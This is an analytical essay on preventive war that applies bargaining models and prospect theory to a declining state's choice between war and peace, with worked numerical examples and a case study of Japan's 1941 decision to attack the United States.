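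The previous calculation also shows why waiting makes sense. Suppose the observer knows about the programme but not how soon it will succeed. If the chance of success before the next period is below one in six, peace is worth more than war, and the observer can still attack next period if the programme has advanced. An early programme can therefore survive for years beside a hostile and stronger state. The record of strikes on nuclear programmes can be checked for this pattern. If the programme succeeds before the observer acts, it is too late for prevention, and Bas and Coe prove that in their model the two states then settle peacefully on terms that reflect the new weapon.

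In Fearon's model, by contrast, the declining state attacks in the first period, before a shift that it knows is coming. The predictions differ because a state that is certain of the shift only worsens its odds by waiting, while one that is unsure may avoid an unnecessary war. Copeland's leaders are closer to Fearon's declining state, because they attack once they believe that decline is unavoidable.

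### Bargaining over power itself

A rising state that cannot credibly promise to restrain its future demands may still be able to limit its future strength. Fearon points out that it can have an incentive to transfer some of the sources of its new power. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make comparable gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to weaken their motive for preventive war.

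In the steep case of the two-period example, the rising state could hold back its growth so that its rival's later chance of victory is 0.2 instead of 0.1. Peace would then be worth 110 to the declining state, the same as war, and 90 to the rising state. The rising state could not credibly promise this division before, but now it can, because the declining state would have enough military power next period to insist on its 10. Thomas Chadefaux has also studied bargaining over power itself. Such a deal holds only if the rising state cannot rebuild quickly or in secret.

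Concessions can also make the problem worse when the disputed good is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finnish leaders feared he would use the new position to demand more, and the Soviet Union went to war. According to Powell, a later model of Fearon's shows that such bargaining does not lead to war if the odds of victory change smoothly with territory. The stronger side then takes one slice after another, each too small to be worth a fight. War can break out when one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. Powell calculates that if war destroys a share *d* of the prize, the jump in the odds must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to guarantee a war between patient states. The threshold is the same for a sudden rise in power.

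Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that rising states limit themselves often enough for scholars to have overrated the danger of power shifts. In his model, when the shift is small compared with the cost of an attack, a rising state does nothing or even threatens its rival to extract more concessions. When the shift is larger, it often reassures the declining state. Expensive gestures do not help unless they reduce the commitment problem, either by making it politically damaging for leaders to break a promise or by restricting the state's own military gains.

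Fuerst supports this with three cases. Between 1949 and 1955, West Germany reassured France through the European Coal and Steel Community, plans for a European army, and finally NATO membership, and France accepted its limited rearmament. Between 1933 and 1938, Germany saw that France was unwilling to attack and exploited this to remilitarise the Rhineland and annex the Sudetenland. Between 1952 and 1956, domestic politics kept Egypt from reassuring Israel, which Fuerst considers a major reason for Israel's attack in the Sinai.

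Three cases are too few to show how common reassurance is, and the West German one was unusually favourable because the country was rearming inside an alliance that could restrain it. The Egyptian case shows a cause of war that Fearon's model leaves out because it treats each state as unified. A government may know exactly what would reassure its rival, but domestic politics may prevent it from acting.

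## How loss aversion changes the decision

Under the mild decline, peace is worth 115 to the declining state and war is worth 110, so a risk-neutral leader keeps the peace. Prospect theory, the account of choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, implies that some leaders would fight here, given the same odds, payoffs and offers from the rival. It also implies that others would stay at peace even under the steep decline, where war is worth more on average. These leaders choose differently because they measure gains and losses from different reference points.

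### How prospect theory values outcomes

In prospect theory a person first frames a choice, which means working out the options, their possible outcomes and the reference point, and then values each outcome as a gain or loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated a formula for these values, where *x* is the change from the reference point:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain,

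*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss.

The numbers are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions, each student compared gambles, such as a 25 percent chance of $150 and a 75 percent chance of $50, with a series of sure amounts. Each student received $25 regardless of their choices.

Because the exponent, 0.88, is below 1, each further unit counts for slightly less than the one before. A loss of 200 has a value of −238.3, which is less than twice as bad as the −129.5 for a loss of 100. The loss weight, 2.25, makes a loss of 100 count 2.25 times as much as a gain of 100.

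In prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and high ones too little. The calculations below use the actual probabilities instead. Including this weighting would not reverse the leader's choice at either reference point examined.

### Two effects under one name

In the strict sense, loss aversion means that losses weigh more than equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman measured it by asking students how large a possible win they would need to accept an even chance of losing a given sum. For a possible loss of $100, the median answer was $202. Loss aversion in this sense makes people cautious, because they accept a gamble that could leave them worse off only if it offers a large prize.

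People often seek risk when every option is a loss. The median student considered a 50 percent chance of losing $100 no worse than a sure loss of $42, although the gamble loses $50 on average. The exponent alone would lower the figure from $50 to about $45, and the adjustment of probabilities explains most of the remaining difference. When the chance of a loss was at least 50 percent, 87 percent of the students' choices were risk-seeking. When it was 10 percent or less, 80 percent were risk-averse, much as people buy insurance against unlikely disasters.

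In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon list loss aversion and risk-seeking in losses separately. They connect the first with a dislike of making concessions and the second with a reluctance to settle that prolongs conflicts. Writers on war often call both loss aversion, which is confusing because the two effects can push a declining state in opposite directions.

### Measuring from today's holding

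Suppose the leader of the declining state regards the full yield of the province over both periods, 200, as the state's own. Peace under the mild decline brings 115, which is a certain loss of 85. War brings either 190, a loss of 10, or −10, a loss of 210. Before applying the loss weight, the values are

peace: −(85^0.88) = −49.9,

war: −(0.6 × 10^0.88 + 0.4 × 210^0.88) = −(4.6 + 44.2) = −48.8.

War is slightly less bad, so the state fights, even though peace is worth 5 more on average.

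The loss weight does not affect this decision. It multiplies both values, giving −112.2 for peace and −109.7 for war, and war would still rank higher with a weight of 1 or 10. A leader with no loss aversion in the strict sense would therefore make the same choice. The leader chooses war because of the curvature of the value function. The loss from defeat is about 2.5 times as large as the loss from peaceful decline but counts as only about 2.2 times as bad, and this difference is just enough to make the gamble attractive.

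Curvature has a small effect. This leader treats the war as equivalent to a certain loss of about 83, although its average loss is 90, so curvature adds about 7 to what the war is worth. A risk-neutral leader fights if the state's later chance of victory will be below 0.2, and curvature raises that threshold to about 0.27. The mild decline, to 0.25, falls between these thresholds, so only the leader with curvature fights. Both leaders fight in a steeper decline, and neither does in a much milder one. With an exponent of 0.92 instead of 0.88, the leader with curvature would also keep the peace under the mild decline.

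### Measuring from the declined position

Now consider a leader who has already come to terms with decline and measures from 115, what peace will bring. Peace is then no change and has a value of 0. Victory would be a gain of 75 and defeat a loss of 125, so the value of war is

0.6 × 75^0.88 − 0.4 × 2.25 × 125^0.88 = 26.8 − 63.0 = −36.2.

When the state accepts its decline, the loss weight does not cancel, because it applies to defeat but not to victory. Without the weight, the value of war would be about −1.2, and the leader would be nearly indifferent.

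The steep decline shows the effect of strict loss aversion more clearly. In that case, peace is worth 100 and war is worth 110 on average, so a risk-neutral leader fights. A leader who measures from 100 sees war as a gain of 90 or a loss of 110, values it at −24.9 against 0 for peace, and stays at peace. Without the extra weight on losses, war would have a positive value and this leader would fight too.

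| | Mild decline, measured from 200 | Mild decline, measured from 115 | Steep decline, measured from 200 | Steep decline, measured from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of peace | −112.2 | 0 | −129.5 | 0 |
| Value of war | −109.7 | −36.2 | −109.7 | −24.9 |
| Choice under prospect theory | War | Peace | War | Peace |
| Choice of a risk-neutral leader | Peace | Peace | War | War |

In this example, a leader who has accepted the decline never fights, however steep it is, because peace always leaves the state at least this period's 100. Anyone who explains a preventive war by prospect theory therefore has to show that the leader had not accepted the decline.

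Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that there is no formal theory of how people frame a choice, and Levy calls prospect theory "a reference-dependent theory without a theory of the reference point". People usually measure gains and losses from their current position, but expectations, aspirations and social norms can shift the reference point. *Winning the War of Words*, a book on political rhetoric, gives the example of a leader who regards a territory as his in spirit, though not in law, and may take greater risks to acquire it.

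Experiments give some reason to expect a declining state's leader to measure from 200. According to Levy, people adjust to gains almost at once and to losses slowly. After a run of losses, they tend to keep measuring from where they started and take risks to get back there. In the example, the state also still holds the whole province when it decides, so its current and past positions are the same. But a leader who has expected decline for decades might measure from the lower position.

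### Applying the theory to war

The political scientist Robert Jervis was among the first to apply these findings to international politics, in *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992). If leaders run greater risks to keep what they have than to get more, fear should lead to war more often than ambition does. Jervis had argued in an earlier article, *War and Misperception*, that confidence in winning a war is most dangerous when leaders are also pessimistic about politics and diplomacy. The declining state in the example is in this position because it has a good chance of winning now and can expect a poor settlement later.

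Levy also hypothesized that leaders should find it easier to cooperate in sharing gains than in sharing losses, and that past losses should keep influencing their decisions. States should find it easier to deter a rival from making gains than from recovering losses. Bargainers who treat their own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains will reach fewer agreements than rational models predict. For two states negotiating over a shift in power, this is an obstacle in addition to the commitment problem.

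The political scientist Rose McDermott tested the theory on American presidents in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). She argued that President Carter was facing losses at home and abroad when he approved the risky 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, which failed. President Eisenhower, who was in a better position during the 1956 Suez crisis, took the more cautious course of refusing to support his British and French allies. Neither decision was about preventive war, and with so few cases, other differences between the presidents could explain the contrast.

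A larger study, *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* in *Political Psychology*, points the same way. It examined 100 trade disputes that the United States had started and found that American policymakers were more resolute when trying to avoid losses than when pursuing gains. But standing firm is much less dangerous in a trade dispute than in a war, and it is different from accepting a gamble that is worse on average. Johnson and Tierney (2019) claim more broadly in *Bad World* that states dwell on losses more than gains and on threats more than opportunities.

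Kahneman and Renshon connect people's willingness to take risks to avoid losses with wars already under way. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes their example of a choice between a sure loss of $890 and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of losing nothing and a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the gamble, although it loses $900 on average. Kahneman and Renshon see a similar choice in the decision to keep fighting in Iraq, since withdrawal would have made the loss certain.

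### Levy's doubts

Levy thinks the laboratory findings are sound but much harder to apply to states. In an experiment, the researcher chooses the reference point and states the odds, whereas a historian studying a foreign policy crisis has to infer both. When Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, he may already have regarded it as his, so that withdrawal would have been a loss. He may equally have taken the position before the invasion as his reference point, found that position unacceptable and judged the risk of war tolerable. Without independent evidence of how he saw the choice, either explanation fits his behaviour.

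Experiments also tend to offer a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, while leaders usually choose between two gambles. The difference matters in the numerical example, where peace is a certain loss of 85. Suppose instead that the state has a 0.85 chance of losing the whole of next period's yield and a 0.15 chance that its decline stops and it loses nothing. Peace is still worth 115 on average, but for a leader whose reference point is 200, its value before the loss weight is applied rises from −49.9 to −48.9, almost equal to the −48.8 for war. Risk-seeking in losses gives the leader a strong reason to fight only if the decline looks certain.

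Levy notes that people who tend to gamble when facing losses may stop doing so when the possible loss is catastrophic. A leader who expects defeat to destroy the state might therefore be cautious even when every option is bad. Evidence from choices about small sums of money is least informative about the major wars Copeland studies, which may eliminate a great power.

States also rarely decide as one person. Levy accepts that a dominant leader such as Hitler or Stalin can come close to deciding alone, but in other states a group decides, and groups can be bolder or more cautious than their members. Members who frame the choice differently may settle on a compromise that mixes gains and losses, which would weaken the effect of loss aversion. An official who already wants war may also describe peace as a loss to persuade colleagues, in which case the preference causes the frame. Domestic politics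 could strengthen the effect, however. If voters punish losses more than they reward gains, a leader who is not loss-averse may still act as if he were.

Levy argues that anyone who explains a war by prospect theory must show that it fits the evidence better than an ordinary calculation of costs and benefits, because expected utility theory is simpler and needs fewer parameters. Levy doubts that historical cases can settle which theory of choice is right, and would leave that question to experiments and to fields such as insurance, where stakes are easier to measure.

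### How well the findings hold up

Economists long suspected that the experimental patterns would disappear once people had real money at stake and a chance to learn. Levy reviewed their attempts to show this and concluded that the patterns usually weakened but did not disappear. In one experiment, Chinese students could earn three times their normal monthly income in a single session. The larger payments somewhat affected their attitudes to risk, but the students still gave too much weight to small probabilities.

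In 2020 an international team repeated 17 of the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched the original for 94 percent of the questions, although most effects were smaller. Five of the six main effects appeared in every country. The sixth and weakest was the reflection effect, the switch from avoiding risk among gains to seeking it among losses, which is the effect that leads to war in the example. It appeared in 73 percent of the comparisons across questions and countries. For one pair of questions, it appeared in only 16 percent of countries, because participants were almost indifferent in both versions.

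*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss weight of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. A Healthcare Economist blog post, *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), compares this with two earlier meta-analyses with lower estimates. One, of 33 studies of consumers' brand choices, estimated the weight at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. The other, of 17 studies of lotteries with both gains and losses, estimated it at 1.31.

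This disagreement hardly affects the example. For the leader who measures from 200, the loss weight cancels out. The leader who has accepted the steep decline stays at peace as long as the weight is above about 1.26, and even the smallest of these estimates is higher than that. Knowing the exact degree of loss aversion would therefore help little in predicting when a declining state attacks.

Loss aversion is also less common than the averages suggest. In three representative US surveys, which used real payments and had 3,000 participants in total, about half the participants were willing to accept gambles that would lose them money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found 70 to 90 percent of people to be loss-averse. In the surveys, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which gives some reason to expect it among national leaders, though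 the surveys did not study leaders.

The marketing scholars David Gal and Derek Rucker reject the idea that loss aversion is a general principle. Collins, in *The case against loss aversion*, concludes from their critique that the effect in risky bets depends on whether the stakes are material and whether turning down the bet counts as keeping the status quo. Leaders deciding on a war face material stakes, but what counts as the status quo during a power shift is open to interpretation.

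A newer dispute is about whether these patterns reflect attitudes to risk at all. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10 percent chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10 percent of $25 for certain. Valuing a mirror takes only arithmetic. Participants nonetheless undervalued and overvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, and the people who showed a pattern strongly in one task tended to show it in the other. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes people make when a problem is complex.

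Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attribute his results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions, and they accounted for the similarity between lotteries and mirrors. They also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in previous studies. Oprea replied that some of this criticism refutes claims he had not made, and that he had argued only that complexity influences how people value lotteries. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, addressed to the blog where Simonsohn had published the criticism, he added that his article does not reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour. Another critic accepts Oprea's results but thinks they support prospect theory, since researchers had known for decades that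 riskless problems can produce the same irrational patterns.

Both sides agree that people often choose between lotteries as prospect theory describes, but they disagree about why. The cause would matter for a leader considering war. If people simply prefer a gamble to a certain loss, a leader would still prefer the gamble after advisers had clearly explained the odds and average outcomes. If the pattern arises because lotteries are complex to evaluate, clear advice should weaken it. However, a decision for war is far more complicated than any of Oprea's tasks, and the advisers would have to estimate the odds themselves.

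## Rational gambles when every alternative is bad

In the examples so far, peace has left the declining state with at least 100, so a war with poor odds would have made no sense to a risk-neutral leader. Poor odds can be worth taking if peace offers much less. Suppose the rival is about to seize the whole province, which makes peace worth nothing, and the declining state has only a 15 percent chance of winning a war now. The war is worth

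0.15 × 200 − 10 = 20,

so a risk-neutral leader fights, although the state will probably lose. Defeat would leave the state only 10 worse off than peace, while victory would leave it 190 better off. The leader would fight at any chance above 5 percent.

A leader who chooses as prospect theory describes would also fight, whether he measures gains and losses from 200 or has already accepted losing everything. Only a refusal would reveal much about the leader's attitude to risk. A leader with the square-root utility described earlier, measured from the worst outcome, would refuse this war and fight only if the chance of winning were at least about 22 percent.

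A greater taste for risk does not always make a declining state more willing to fight. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, reworks a 1992 model in which a declining state resists a rising state's demands until its own prospects become too poor, then gives way. In the notes, a leader who likes risk more resists longer, up to a point. The original model uses a different formula for the leader's preferences, and over most of its range a leader who likes risk more gives way sooner. In both versions, the state resists longer if it is declining faster or if the costs of war are lower.

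### Survival thresholds

A leader can also rationally choose a war that is worth less on average than peace. Suppose the state will collapse unless it keeps at least 150 of the 200, perhaps because it cannot feed its cities or pay its army with less, and the leader cares only about the state's survival. Under the mild decline, peace guarantees 115, so the state collapses. War gives it a 0.6 chance of getting 190 and surviving. The leader therefore fights, even though the war is worth only 110 on average.

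This choice fits expected utility theory if any outcome of 150 or more has a utility of 1 and any lower outcome has a utility of 0. Leaders in Copeland's theory also maximise their state's chance of survival, but a bad peace can destroy their state, just as a lost war can. A leader who will lose office unless he keeps the province may have his own threshold, even if the state would survive without the province.

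A leader with a survival threshold can easily look like one who seeks risk in losses. He gambles when peace would leave the state below the survival threshold of 150, and is cautious when peace would keep it safe. If peace were worth 160, he would refuse a war with a 90 percent chance of victory, even though that war would be worth 170 on average.

Rewording the options can move a reference point but not a threshold. Tomonori Kobayashi (2025), in *プロスペクト理論からみた対米開戦*, a Japanese naval staff college article that applies prospect theory to Japan's decision for war in 1941, gives a medical example. Far more people chose an operation when told that 90 percent of patients survive it than when told that 10 percent die. Similarly, an adviser might persuade a leader who measures from 200 to regard 115 as the state's normal position, and the leader would then choose peace. To change the mind of a leader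 with a threshold of 150, the adviser would have to show that the state could survive on less, because 115 would still be too little however the options were worded.

The two leaders also respond differently to concessions. Suppose the rising state can raise the value of peace by handing something over immediately, while the declining state's chance of winning a war stays at 0.6:

| Value of peace | Risk-neutral leader | Leader who measures losses from 200 | Leader who needs 150 |
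|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | Peace | War | War |
| 125 | Peace | Peace | War |
| 150 | Peace | Peace | Peace |

A concession of 10 is enough for the leader who measures from 200, but the leader with the threshold needs a concession of 35.

This distinction is harder to apply to real leaders, who have to guess where the threshold lies. An adviser who says that the state cannot survive without the province may be informing the leader or exaggerating the loss.

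### The oil embargo and the autumn conferences

Japan's decision to attack the United States in December 1941 is hard for any theory of rational war to explain. The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and several Japanese leaders doubted Japan could win a long war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had allied with Germany and Italy in 1940. In July 1941 it occupied southern Indochina, which put its forces within reach of the British and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia.

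President Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets. According to Jeffrey Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), Roosevelt wanted to keep some oil flowing, but his officials refused every request for a licence, and Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too. Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, at least three quarters of it from the United States. Its stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal consumption and less in a war.

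Japan could wait while its oil ran out, or it could accept the American terms and withdraw from China and Indochina in return for renewed trade. It could also seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, which its leaders came to believe would mean war with the United States.

The navy at first had doubts about war. *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton's US Army history, reports that the navy's chief of staff, Admiral Osami Nagano, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and might not win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised leaving the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with the United States. The head of the Planning Board, Teiichi Suzuki, expected Japan to collapse within two years under the blockade and urged a quick decision between war and peace.

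On 6 September an Imperial Conference, a meeting of civilian and military leaders in the Emperor's presence, decided to keep negotiating while preparing for war by late October. Suzuki warned the conference that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. Nagano, who now accepted war if diplomacy failed, stressed in his *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* that oil stocks were shrinking day by day.

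Prime Minister Prince Fumimaro Konoye invited four of his ministers to his home on 12 October to discuss war and peace. According to JACAR, Japan's official archive of historical records, Konoye and his foreign minister suggested withdrawing troops from China, and the army minister, General Hideki Tojo, strongly opposed it. Konoye resigned within days. Tojo succeeded him, and the Emperor instructed him to reconsider the September decision. After nearly continuous meetings, another Imperial Conference on 5 November reached much the same conclusion, with a deadline at the end of the month. In its reply in late November, the United States again called for withdrawal from China and Indochina, and on 1 December the Japanese government formally decided on war.

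### The case for a rational gamble

The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted by Record, calls the idea that the Japanese were irrational "highly misleading". He defines a rational decision as a conscious calculation to maximise utility based on consistent values, and he thinks the Japanese decision qualifies because the leaders debated "two repugnant alternatives" at length. *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War* (Levi and Tetlock, 1980) gives this view some support. It compared translated statements from early and late in the crisis and found only weak evidence that stress had simplified the leaders' thinking.

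The leaders' forecasts also gave them a reason to fight soon. At the end of 1941 the Japanese navy had about 70 percent of the American navy's total tonnage. Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026) reports that Nagano compared war to an operation that gave a dying patient a 30 percent chance, though this personal blog is a weak source for the exact figure. Nagano put the chance at zero if Japan waited until the end of 1942. A patient who will otherwise die does not need a taste for risk to agree to the operation.

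Copeland's theory of major war fits Japan poorly because Japan had no marked superiority over the United States. His later work on trade expectations fits better, since Japan's leaders expected to remain cut off from oil and therefore to decline.

The comparison with an operation is weak in that Japan could instead have settled with the United States. Suzuki's forecasts of what would happen if the embargo continued were a reason not to wait, but the United States was offering to restore trade if Japan withdrew. If Japan needed only oil to survive, it could have had it without a war.

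The rational explanation therefore needs a reason for Japan to reject the settlement. In a paper prepared for the September conference, the army and navy ministries argued that if Japan made concessions for a temporary peace, the United States would grow stronger and "demand more and more concessions". This is a commitment problem in the sense of Fearon and Powell, since the United States could not have committed itself to making no further demands. An oil supply that Washington could cut off again might also have fallen short of what Japan's leaders thought the state needed.

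The leaders' estimates of the war itself were much less careful. The army, which drove the decision, had never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy. According to the September paper, Japan could not expect an American surrender and had to rely on a change in American public opinion, perhaps after Japanese victories or the defeat of Britain. The historian Sarah Paine said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Tojo put the odds at 50–50 and that Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, was less hopeful. The leaders may have reasoned consistently from these estimates, but the estimates had little basis.

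### The case for loss aversion

According to the psychological explanation, Japan's leaders rejected the settlement because they saw it as a loss. If people adjust slowly to losses, as Levy argues, these leaders would probably have kept counting conquests among their possessions even after those conquests had become a burden. Taliaferro explains both the war in China and the decision to fight the United States by leaders' refusal to accept losses.

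Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, coded transcripts of Japanese leaders' 1941 deliberations and found results consistent with prospect theory. They took the leaders' reference point to be Japan's planned sphere in East Asia, so any compromise with the United States counted as a loss. Kobayashi objects that they used only statements made from July onwards, as the negotiations were failing. Such statements cannot distinguish loss aversion from groupthink, the pressure to agree that builds up in a close group under stress. He also thinks they were wrong to treat the army, navy and civilian ministers as one decision maker.

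Kobayashi's own explanation focuses on the army, beginning with its first ambitions in Manchuria. Officers wanted resources for a future total war, and when Manchuria supplied fewer than they had hoped, they pushed further into China. In 1938 the general staff planned to reduce its forces there gradually if the war was not over by the end of 1940, but it gave way when commanders in China objected. By 1941, withdrawal would have meant admitting that ten years of expansion had been for nothing.

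The best evidence that loss aversion influenced Japan's decision for war is Tojo's speech to the Imperial Conference on 5 November 1941. He argued against withdrawing from China by listing Japan's sacrifices there: a million men sent, well over a hundred thousand casualties and bereaved families, four years of hardship and tens of billions of yen. He said Japan had to make these bear fruit. Neither war nor withdrawal could undo the sacrifices, so a leader maximising expected utility would have ignored them. Tojo may have been speaking for an army that would not have tolerated withdrawal, in which case the argument reflects domestic politics as much as his own view.

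Kobayashi goes too far when he claims that a rational army could never have chosen war because defeat would bring enormous destruction as well as forced withdrawal. He compares withdrawal with defeat, but the army was comparing withdrawal with a gamble that might succeed.

### How bad a settlement had to look

Neither explanation works unless Japan's leaders thought a settlement was worth very little. In the numerical example, a war with Nagano's reported 30 percent chance of success is worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50, so a risk-neutral leader fights only if a settlement is worth less than that. A leader who measures gains and losses from 200 with Tversky and Kahneman's value function fights only if a settlement is worth less than about 55, or about 79 if their probability weights are included. At these odds, neither leader would turn down the 115 that peace brings under the mild decline. Japan's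 real stakes had no such units, but the example suggests that risk-seeking alone, at the strength found in experiments, would not have led Japan to war, so the more important question is why a settlement looked so bad to its leaders.

Some statements from 1941 fit both explanations. On the eve of the attack, the president of the Privy Council, Yoshimichi Hara, said that giving in would cost Japan its gains from the wars with China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05. He was judging losses against a long-held position, as prospect theory would predict, but he also said that the country's existence was in danger. Nagano had argued in September that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and "would rather go down fighting". If both courses meant ruin, even a small chance of success was a reason to fight. But Nagano also seems to have valued fighting for its own sake, which a calculation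 of odds leaves out.

Nagano's change of mind since the summer is just as ambiguous. By then the United States had refused to arrange a meeting between Roosevelt and Konoye until the two governments had settled their main disputes. Nagano may have concluded that no tolerable settlement was possible, which would be a rational response to new information. He may also have come to see the American terms as a humiliation.

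Konoye's position is harder to reconcile with a survival threshold. On 14 October he urged Tojo to "give in for a time" over troops in China to avoid war with the United States. He had heard the same fuel forecasts as Tojo and still thought Japan could accept withdrawal, so the forecasts cannot explain why Tojo refused. The two men must have differed over what Japan would lose by withdrawing or over whether the Americans would then demand more. This account comes from Konoye's *Memoirs of Prince Konoye*, and he had a reason to present himself as the man who tried to prevent the war. But he wrote the memoirs between October 1941 and March 1942, well before Japan's defeat could have influenced them.

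## Theories that combine loss aversion with power shifts

The explanations of Japan's choice in 1941 depended on how bad a settlement looked to its leaders, but a rival can offer better terms. In the numerical example, the rising state offered the same terms whatever the declining state's attitude to losses. A rival that knew it faced a leader unwilling to accept losses would have a reason to offer more, and game theorists have modelled this kind of bargaining. Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the distribution of power, have used prospect theory to explain why leaders take risks when their state's position is declining.

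### When the rival responds

Under the mild decline, a leader who measures losses from 200 fights unless peace is worth about 117.1. Peace so far has been worth 115, made up of the 100 that the state keeps this period and the 15 that a risk-neutral state would accept next period. This leader would hold out for more than 15. If he still regards next period's whole yield of 100 as his own, a war then would leave him 10 short if he won and 110 short if he lost. Before the loss weight, which cancels out again, he values that war at

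−(0.25 × 10^0.88 + 0.75 × 110^0.88) = −(1.9 + 46.9) = −48.8.

That is as bad as a certain loss of about 83, so he accepts nothing below about 17. The rising state would get only 65 from a war, so it gives him 17 and keeps 83. The best available peace is now worth about 117.0. The declining state still fights, but it prefers war by only about 0.1, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Curvature adds about 7 to the value of a war now and about 2 to what the state can extract next period, so bargaining offsets only part of the effect. If the later chance of victory is 0.2, a risk-neutral leader is indifferent between war and peace, but a leader who measures gains and losses from 200 can expect a peace worth 111.7 and needs 117.1 to choose it over war. He fights when the later chance falls below about 0.25, compared with 0.27 when the offer was fixed.

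These results depend heavily on the parameters. With an exponent of 0.89 instead of 0.88, the leader keeps the peace under the mild decline. Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights matter even more. They did not change the choice when the offer was fixed at 115, but in bargaining they lead the weakened state to overrate its small chance of winning and hold out for about 30.

| | Risk-neutral leader | Measures from 200, actual probabilities | Measures from 200, weighted probabilities |
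|---|---|---|---|
| Value peace must have to prevent war | 110 | 117.1 | 118.8 |
| Best peace, mild decline | 115 | 117.0 | 130.0 |
| Best peace, steep decline | 100 | 100.9 | 114.4 |
| Fights if the later chance is below | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

With the weights included, the leader who hates losing the province is less likely to start a war than the risk-neutral one. His stubbornness next period makes the threat to fight for a share credible, which the declining state could not do by making a promise to itself. This works only if the rising state knows he will be stubborn. If it took him for a risk-neutral leader, it would offer 15, and he would fight at odds of one in four.

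*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) restates Fearon's condition for war as the amount the declining state must receive today to make up for bargaining from weakness later. Peace is possible only if that amount is no more than one period's yield. In the two-period example with a mild decline, the risk-neutral leader needs 95 of this period's 100. The leader who measures gains and losses from 200 needs 100.1, so no feasible offer satisfies him.

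This assumes that the leader's reference point does not adjust before next period. Suppose that by then his government has come to regard 15 as its normal share. The loss weight would no longer cancel out, and the government would settle for about 5. Peace would be worth only 105, so even a risk-neutral leader who foresaw this would fight today. The economist Shalev similarly found that a bargainer's share falls as her loss aversion rises, in a model of two loss-averse bargainers based on John Nash's formula for how two people divide a gain.

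### Threats when the status quo is declining

Writers who apply prospect theory to crises often claim that a state avoids risk when it values the status quo positively and accepts risk when it values the status quo negatively. Carlson and Dacey (2006), in *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo*, tested these claims in a standard deterrence model. A Challenger chooses whether to threaten a Defender. If threatened, the Defender can give in or resist, and if it resists, the Challenger must back down or fight. The Challenger does not know the Defender's preferences, and the status quo is getting worse. Carlson and Dacey solved the game once for a Challenger that maximises expected utility and once for a Challenger that follows prospect theory.

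They found that neither claim holds in general, and that under some conditions both are false. An analyst who knows that the Challenger dislikes the status quo, and how likely it is to lose, still cannot predict its choice without knowing how the status quo compares with the other main outcomes. In the example of the province, fixed offers of 115 and 120 are both losses to the leader who measures from 200, but he fights only when offered 115.

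Carlson and Dacey had used a simpler version in *Sequential Decision Analysis of the Traditional Deterrence Game* (2004), with the value of the status quo fixed at zero. Even in that version, the two decision rules led the Challenger to opposite choices for some combinations of payoffs and probabilities. *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) reports that the decision to threaten can be "remarkably sensitive" to the model's parameters, including very small changes in the value of the status quo. Nobody can measure so precisely how much a real government values the status quo, so a prediction that depends on such small differences has little practical use.

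### Which reference point?

Butler (2007), in *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, gave the two states in Fearon's bargaining model Tversky and Kahneman's value function and weighted probabilities. He compared four types of reference point, which produce different bargaining behaviour: one based on power, one based on equity, variants of the status quo, and an extreme type he calls "I-want-it-all". In the example they might look like this, with the value of peace fixed at 115:

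| Reference point | Declining state measures from | Rising state measures from | Declining state's choice, mild decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (chance of victory × 200) | 120 | 80 | Peace |
| Equity (an equal split) | 100 | 100 | Peace |
| Status quo | 200 | 0 | War |
| "I want it all" | 200 | 200 | War |

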